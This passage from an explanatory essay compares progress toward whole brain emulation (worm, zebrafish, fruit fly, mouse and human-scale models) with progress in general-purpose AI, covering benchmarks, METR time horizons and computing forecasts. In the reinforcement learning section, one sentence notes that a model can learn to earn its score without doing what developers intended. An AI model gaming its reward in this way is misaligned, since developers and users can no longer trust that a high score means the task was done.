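Measuring the neurons directly is difficult too. To record from them with an electrode, an experimenter has to cut the worm open and hold it still, and can reach only one or a few cells at a time. Modellers have therefore had to borrow values for many ion channels from other species. Fluorescence microscopes can follow more cells, but software easily loses track of individual neurons because a crawling worm bends into loops and its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second. In one of the largest datasets, Atanas and colleagues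 (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at 1.7 images a second.

Pooling data from many worms is of limited help because 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same sex and age, and nobody knows how much these differences matter. The research is also scattered across laboratories, none of which has all the necessary skills. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by systematically stimulating every neuron and measuring how the others respond, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

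Critics of emulation often cite the worm C. elegans. Scientists don't yet understand the worm's parts, so their failure to build a working copy is not a strong counterexample. But it does show that a connectome provides only a fraction of component-level understanding, which is a reason to doubt that a human emulation would quickly follow from a human connectome.

### Larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva a few days old has a transparent brain, so a microscope can record activity in most of it. In 2025, Lueckmann and colleagues released ZAPBench, a two-hour recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish. They held its head still and showed it moving patterns, flashes and other visual scenes while electrodes on its motor nerves detected its attempts to swim. The microscope imaged the brain only about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly to follow the fastest neurons. Wang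 and colleagues (2023) used a voltage-sensitive protein to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, fast enough to detect individual spikes, but they presented data from only one fish.

Several teams have imaged whole larval brains with electron microscopes. Software has traced the neurons in one of them, and people are still correcting its mistakes. The most useful map may be of the ZAPBench fish, because researchers could then compare each neuron's connections with its activity. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected this map in about a year. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, still describes work on fish and mice as ongoing.

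The best evidence for the emulation approach in zebrafish comes from a very simple model. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of one fish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes in position. In their model, each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights based on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each population of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. One fish's wiring was therefore enough to predict something about how the same circuit works in others, although the circuit occupies only a few per cent of the brain.

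Two other models are better described as simulations. Each unit in simZFish (Liu and colleagues, 2024) represents a population of neurons, and the team fitted the network to recordings of fish swimming against apparent drift. The network can hold a simulated fish, or a real robot, in place in moving water by sight alone. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the raw ZAPBench video to predict the next frames of brain activity. It has no body and no model of how the fish sees. Training it first on two other fish didn't improve its predictions, though one failed attempt doesn't rule out transfer between individuals.

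### The fruit fly

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal with a complete connectome. The FlyWire consortium published its map of a female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, another consortium published a map of a male's whole central nervous system, having released an earlier version the year before. The male map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Even with AI doing much of the tracing, it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It is the first fly map in which an intact neck joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs.

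Researchers can recognise the same cell types in different flies, which is encouraging for emulation. If neurons of a type behave alike, experimenters could measure a few and apply the results to the rest. But the maps also show that small differences between the sexes can spread through the wiring. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form between the sexes, yet 12% are wired differently. The distinctive neurons are concentrated in regions associated with decisions and the control of behaviour, where a generic fly model would be most likely to go wrong.

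Recording activity in the fly's brain has proved harder than mapping it. Flies breathe through air-filled tubes, which run through the brain and scatter light. Some microscopes can cover nearly the whole brain many times a second, but they blur neighbouring neurons together. Schaffer and colleagues (2023) recorded single cells in about the top third of the brain, though they had trouble separating the deeper ones.

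Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the first model to take full advantage of the FlyWire map. It has more than 127,400 neurons, just over 90% of the brain. Each follows the integrate-and-fire rule. The influence of neuron j on neuron i is

w_ij = W · s_j · n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, and s_j is +1 if j excites other neurons or −1 if it inhibits them. The sign comes from software that predicts each neuron's main chemical transmitter. W is a single number for the entire brain, and it was the only one the team had to fit. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum.

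The team then activated different taste neurons in the model and compared the predicted responses of other neurons with their activity in live flies. They also silenced neurons in the model to find which ones were needed for feeding, and checked the results in flies with the same neurons genetically silenced. In live flies, they used light to switch on neurons that the model had predicted would trigger feeding. The model also identified the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when they are touched. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One new finding was that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, inhibit feeding.

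I̶t is impressive that one fitted number was enough.

This is the best evidence so far that wiring and a simple rule for how neurons behave can reproduce the causes of an animal's behaviour, at least for feeding and grooming. Outside those circuits, the model is very limited. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, so most of the virtual brain is silent most of the time. It has no gap junctions, it treats dopamine as ordinary excitation, and its synapses never change. It contains enough neurons to count as a whole brain, but it hasn't reached rung 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder because it lacks even a normal waking state. Philip Shiu, the paper's first author, also co-wrote the survey that reports the 91% figure.

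Training can fill in some of what a connectome leaves out. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons then responded most strongly to the same directions of motion as those in real flies. This match depended heavily on having the correct wiring and knowing whether each connection excites or inhibits. Cowley and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network mainly on the behaviour of courting male flies, including males with particular types of visual neuron silenced. The network's internal activity had a correlation of only 35% with recordings from real neurons.

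### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, beside an animation of its brain activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. The team had joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints.

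The system works in steps of 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust or sugar activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. Software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses in the next step.

The connectome helps determine what the simulated fly does, but controllers trained to imitate real flies move its legs. The engineers used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They describe the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. The model can't learn, and it leaves out the nerve cord, which coordinates walking in a real fly.

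*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, points out that a short script could replace the brain model. If the script made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk, the video would look much the same. This is a good objection to treating the video as evidence of an upload, but it doesn't undermine the earlier tests of Shiu's model, which compared individual neurons with those in real flies.

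Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model they called a digital sphinx. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network connected to the body in this way might also make it walk. Eon hadn't published full details, so Turaga couldn't tell whether its model was any more accurate than a random one.

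The two models may differ slightly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join its components, while Eon describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, the walking comes mainly from training. The scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx* for the journal eLife agreed with its warning but said the paper also lacked rigour. The team hadn't tested a random network or a shuffled connectome, so nobody knew whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. It might have, because walking needs a rhythm and a worm's nervous system also produces rhythms.

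Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Eon's real contribution was to connect a brain model and a body in a loop, a setup that will be useful for testing better models.

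### The mouse

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. The best mouse dataset, from a project called MICrONS, covers the cubic millimetre of visual cortex described earlier. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each, so they can compare what many of the neurons did with how they were connected. But people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons, and the whole block is 0.2% of the brain. Teams are now working towards blocks of ten cubic millimetres, which would cover 2 to 3%.

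Other experiments record more of the brain but in less detail. Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the top of the cortex, but at only two images a second. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but a single experiment captures at most a few thousand neurons. To record more neurons, the International Brain Laboratory combined electrode data from 115 mice performing the same task, sampling 267 brain areas. This is excellent coverage for studying how mice make decisions, but it doesn't describe the complete brain activity of any one mouse.

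There is no detailed model of a whole mouse brain. In May 2026, the Allen Institute in Seattle cited a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about a third of 1% of the neurons in a mouse brain. Such models use rules to infer most of the connections from partial data. They can resemble mouse cortex in general without matching that of any particular mouse, so nobody could use one to recover what a mouse had learned.

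### Models on the scale of a human brain

Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the level of synapses. They have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified. Recordings of single human neurons come from patients undergoing medical treatment and cover extremely small areas.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, which Schons calls the closest thing yet to a true model of the human brain. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

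The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. An MRI scan can show the large bundles of fibres that connect regions of the brain, but not individual neurons or the synapses between them. Many different brains would produce the same scan, so the software had to generate a wiring diagram consistent with it. The data contained almost nothing of what the researcher had learned or remembered. The run is good evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons in a human brain, but it provides almost no evidence about copying a person.

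Stanford University's Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, takes a different approach. It aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from around 100 people over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that private donors are paying for it and that questions remain about how useful and feasible it is. Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and in separate sessions, wearable magnetic sensors will time it to within about a millisecond.

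The team will train a neural network on these data to predict brain activity and behaviour. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to test the network more carefully than many brain models are tested: on conditions it wasn't trained on, on other groups' data and against simpler models.

The network still won't copy anyone's wiring, because the scanners don't measure it. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and the scanner detects their combined effect on blood flow. The project's most ambitious hypothesis is that matching both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, will let the model reconstruct activity in finer detail than either recording shows, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Even if this works, the model would not map synapses, and the researchers plan to train it on data from many people at once.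 The result would be a simulation, which could be very useful to doctors predicting how a patient's brain will respond to treatment. The institute presents it as a predictive model rather than a copy of a person.

### Missing recordings and missing tests

No one has recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in the brain of any species. The fish recordings come closest in coverage but are too slow to capture every spike, and faster methods reach fewer neurons. The gap is much larger in mammals. Measuring all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 7,000 times as many as in the million-neuron recording. Most recordings also last only minutes or hours, too short to show much about how an animal learns over its life.

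Researchers also rarely have both wiring and activity from the same animal. The MICrONS mouse provides both for a tiny piece of cortex, and the ZAPBench fish should eventually provide them for most of a brain. The published fly connectomes came from animals whose brain activity nobody had recorded on a large scale, so modellers have to combine the wiring of one fly with the activity of others. Even with matched data, they would still need experiments that interfere with chosen neurons, and Pospisil and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to make these more manageable in the fly. Only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons in its brain are connected, so researchers could reduce the work about 10,000-fold by concentrating on those pairs, if unconnected neurons have little direct influence on each other. In the worm, neuropeptides carry signals between unconnected neurons, which is a reason to be cautious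 about that assumption.

The field also has no agreed test of whether an emulation has succeeded. ZAPBench standardises comparisons of brain activity predictions, but a network can do well on it without any built-in knowledge of neurons. Judging a model by its behaviour is no more reliable, as the digital sphinx showed. One of the eLife reviewers asked how the sphinx's makers could have discovered that it was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for clear definitions and criteria for success. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework, which would need outside scrutiny because the company would be judging its own product.

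Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to combine brain activity, behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. Responses to interference seem the hardest to fake. If silencing a neuron makes a real fly stop feeding, silencing the same neuron in the model should have the same effect. The test would have to use neurons whose silencing wasn't covered in the model's training data, since Cowley's team trained its model on data that included silenced flies. It should also compare the model with a version with shuffled connections. If the shuffled version does equally well, the real wiring isn't responsible for the result.

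The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect to be able to emulate a full zebrafish or fruit fly brain in three to eight years. Unless they agree on a test before then, they may disagree about whether anyone has done it.

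## How far AI built for particular tasks has got

AI developers have many tests of success, while brain modellers have no agreed one, but new models keep reaching the top of those tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. No one had to copy a brain or explain how a brain does mathematics to achieve this.

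### From one system per task to one model for many

For most of AI's history, a program that did one thing well was useless for anything else. A chess program searched through possible moves and scored the positions they led to. A translation program learned from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists other separate systems for predicting the shapes of proteins, transcribing speech, recommending products and matching photographs of the same face. Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that using one name for them all wrongly suggests that a single technology can do all these things.

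The term "task-specific" fits older AI systems better than the newest ones. OpenAI reports that a single model, Astra, achieves leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and operating ordinary computer programs.

Researchers first replaced hand-written rules with networks that learned from examples, but they still trained a new network for each task, usually on examples that people had labelled. Then they found that a network trained to predict text needed only a little extra training to answer questions or sort documents. Larger models could often do a new task from a written instruction alone. Their training text contained translations, computer code and worked problems, so learning to predict it gave them practice at many tasks without separate training for each. More recently, developers have added a second kind of training, in which the model attempts problems and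 a computer marks the answers.

### How training works without a theory of the brain

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) The training program looks up the word that actually came next and computes the error:

L(w) = −log p_w(actual next word | text so far)

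Here w stands for all the weights. The error is zero if the model gave the right word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each weight, which is to say whether raising that weight slightly would make the error larger or smaller. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

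The symbol ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of words.

Reinforcement learning, the second kind of training, rewards results. Suppose the model writes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and four reach the right answer. A checking program gives those four a reward r of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt then changes the weights like this:

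w ← w + η (r − r̄) ∇log p_w(attempt)

A correct attempt scores 0.75 above average, so the model becomes more likely to write something like it. A wrong attempt scores 0.25 below average and becomes less likely.

AI developers can train a model with any learning rule that improves its score, without knowing how a person would solve the problem or even how the model solves it. This is a large advantage over emulation, because people who want to copy a brain have to discover the rule by which its synapses actually change, and they can't yet measure it.

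AI systems trained by reinforcement learning need a score that a computer can work out quickly, many thousands of times. A computer can quickly check whether code passes its tests, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics. A model may also learn to get the score without doing what its developers wanted.

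### A system that still does one job

Specialist systems remain useful, and some have better evidence than any general-purpose model. The Swedish MASAI trial tested one such system on about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the trial's full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

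The trial randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is normal practice. In the other, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas, but people decided whom to call back for more tests.

The main results depend on counting the cancers that screening missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's screening has come back clear and before her next one is due. If screening finds D cancers and I interval cancers appear later, its sensitivity is

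D / (D + I)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI, or 338 / (338 + 82), compared with 73.8% without it, or 262 / (262 + 93). False alarms were no more common with AI, and in interim results radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main purpose on this measure was to establish that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did so.

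Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Even with the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%. A clear fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that the software saves lives. Still, this was a randomised comparison with professionals doing the same job on real patients, and the researchers waited for the missed cancers to appear. AI benchmark scores are rarely backed by comparable evidence.

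### An exam and a proof

General-purpose models have improved much faster than the usual pace of medical trials. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, and the best model they tested on the full set got 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got 74.2% (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The newer model had some advantage because it could use software tools. The starting score was also low by design, since the exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. Even with generous allowances for both, this is a very large improvement in under two years.

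Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Unlike an exam question, the problem had no known answer. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

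The proof shows that such models can do more than recombine answers from their training data. It tells us less about how they perform on work that has no checker, because mathematics in Lean is among the easiest intellectual work to check. Alpöge also helped choose the route. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

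### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI agent on the task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

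p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon.

h measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unsupervised. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third.

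| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripling each year. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

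The individual figures are less reliable than the trend. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and decided by March that this was much too low. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also gives an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 figure, because the model was succeeding at so many tasks that too few hard ones remained to measure it. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements using a set that includes much longer tasks. Most of the human completion times for that set are estimates, as Faisal notes, because paying people to spend weeks on test problems is expensive.

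*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated METR's older results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, and the available data weren't enough to tell whether it had.

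Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem after reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take half an hour. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that AI has improved at a steady rate.

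METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

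A doubling would mean that AI is speeding up researchers by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's ability depends on computing power as well as on algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, N, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery P depends on them equally:

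P ∝ N^½ · C^½

Doubling or tripling P with the same C then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the formula is only a convenient assumption, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

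### Do enough tasks add up to general ability?

This progress suggests a simple argument. AGI means matching skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, which consists of tasks, and AI can do more of those tasks every year. If that continues, AI will eventually be able to do nearly all of them. It will then be AGI by definition, even if no one ever works out what general intelligence is.

The argument depends on the assumption that general ability is just the ability to do the tasks, which seems right for AGI as defined here. If a machine could do all the work without really understanding anything, someone might object to calling it a mind, but it could still do anybody's job.

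It also assumes that an AI able to do each part of a job can do the whole job. Small errors make this doubtful, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real agents do better because they notice and correct mistakes, but they can do so only if something reveals the mistake, such as a failed test or an error message.

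The most doubtful assumption is that the tasks AI has mastered are representative of the rest, or that developers can train it to do the rest in the same way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) object to this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

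Other evidence supports this. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for METR's own research, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

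OpenAI has published similar results about its own staff's use of AI. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), added measurements of how unevenly its agents perform. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the software that runs a finished model. If real work resembled METR's tests, a model with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of three-hour tasks.

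These results are good evidence of a gap, but they don't establish that it is growing. That would require measuring both kinds of task repeatedly, which Kapoor and colleagues have only begun to do. The most direct attempt is by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) the length of real task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The result is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the discrepancy has roughly tripled since June. The calculation converts an index of benchmark scores into hours, which adds a good deal of error. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. A research team doesn't know in advance whether an idea will work, whereas benchmark makers usually try to include only tasks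 that somebody can do.

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI is improving at open-ended work, even though it is behind there. A year ago, METR's staff rated every model's attempts at designing tests as "clearly below the bar". They now rate Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", although they still wouldn't use what it produces. Developers can also make some open-ended work scorable, for example by having experts grade the results, although this is slower and more expensive than running a checking program, and experts disagree. AI could be improving at both open-ended and easily scored tasks while the gap between its performance on them widens.

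The speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with the gap. AI research requires plenty of judgment, but people there can supply it while AI does the rest. OpenAI says its own researchers still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The speed-up also suggests that AI could change the world a great deal before the gap closes.

AI's success at many separate tasks doesn't yet prove that it will reach general ability. Success at tasks whose results can be checked has only partly carried over to other work, and no one knows how long the rest will take. METR has few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. But there is still no good evidence of a kind of cognitive work that training can't improve.

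### Many scores and no finish line

Even perfect measurements of all these tasks wouldn't settle when AI had reached AGI, because people disagree about what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). That definition leaves out work of little economic value and allows for failure at a large minority of the rest, so a system could meet it and still not match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work.

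The scores also lack a common unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with temperature, where each extra degree means the same increase in heat. No measure of AI ability works this way. Ten more points on an exam might be a trivial improvement or an enormous one, depending on which questions were left. We can usually tell that a newer model is better, but it is much harder to tell how much better, or whether progress is speeding up.

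Emulation, by contrast, has a well-defined target. A model would be accurate enough once its errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. But researchers have few benchmarks for measuring how close they are, and most of these cover one circuit or one kind of recording.

AI benchmarks can't track progress towards whole brain emulation. A perfect emulation of a worm would be a historic achievement, but it would score zero on Humanity's Last Exam. Emulations might keep scoring zero until researchers could emulate a brain able to read the questions, so benchmark scores would give almost no warning that whole brain emulation was about to succeed.

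## When each route might reach human-level ability

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI. They could estimate how fine a scan and how powerful a computer an emulation would need, then compare these with what engineers could already build, but they had no similar way to measure progress toward AI. They knew any date would be very uncertain, but even a rough one might show whether AI was likely to arrive before emulation.

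### The computing forecast of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom chose a level of detail for a brain model, counted the parts it would have to track, and worked out how many operations a second a computer would need to simulate them in real time. They then extended the trend in computer prices until that much power cost $1 million. This gives the earliest date somebody could afford the hardware, whether or not anyone knew how to write the software by then.

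At the electrophysiology level, the model follows currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron. They assumed 10^15 compartments in a human brain, 10^3 operations to update one compartment, and 10^4 updates a second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 operations a second

Suppose a dollar buys p operations a second in year t₀, and this amount grows tenfold every D years. A budget of B dollars will then buy C operations a second in the year

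t = t₀ + D · log₁₀(C / (B · p))

For ordinary commercial computers, p was about 2.3 million in 2007 and D was about 6.4 years. The logarithm is 9.6, so the wait is about 61 years, until 2068. Supercomputers were improving faster, with a D of 3.7 years, and the roadmap gives 2033 for them.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | Supercomputer trend | Commercial computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
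| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The supercomputer dates look too early even on the roadmap's own figures. To get 2033, you have to assume that $1 million bought 1.7 × 10^15 operations a second in 2008. That was the speed of Roadrunner, then the world's fastest computer, which cost about $100 million according to an appendix to the roadmap. At that price, the date moves to about 2041. A government willing to spend $1 billion could have the hardware 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend, or 19 years sooner on the other trend.

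Each factor of ten in the estimated computing requirement changes the date by only four to six years. Recent estimates are lower. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, for a brain model with five compartments per neuron. That is about 700 times less than the 2008 figure and, on the faster trend, would bring the date forward by about ten years.

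But affordable hardware hasn't led to emulations. By the roadmap's arithmetic, the hardware to emulate a mouse brain at the electrophysiology level would have become affordable in 2022 on the faster trend, and a honeybee's in 2003, but nobody has emulated either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold the field back, whereas Schons now says the central problem is getting the data to set the neurons' parameters. The 2008 roadmap did warn that technologies specific to emulation, such as inferring what a synapse does from an image of it, would be the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and they had little commercial use.

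Trends in recording brain activity suggest a very different date from trends in computer prices. Schons estimates that the number of measurements researchers can take each second has grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar pace, with researchers recording about 100 times as many neurons at once as they did 25 years ago. If this pace continued, complete recordings of a mouse brain would be about 50 years away and those of a human brain more than 90. Modellers hope to avoid the wait by inferring activity from the brain's structure, but nobody knows how well that will work for a whole brain.

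The claim that emulation's distance from its goal could be measured was half right. Emulation still has the clearer goal, but reaching it means closing several gaps, and the easiest gap to measure was not the most important. AI still has no agreed endpoint, but its progress is now measured far better than emulation's.

### Sandberg's model of the uncertainties

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to account for scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg's model generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it drew:

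- a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, with a variance of one level;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely;
- a future path for computer prices, based on an S-shaped curve fitted to a random resample of past data, so that progress eventually slows down;
- a year in the next three decades when research on scanning whole brains begins in earnest;
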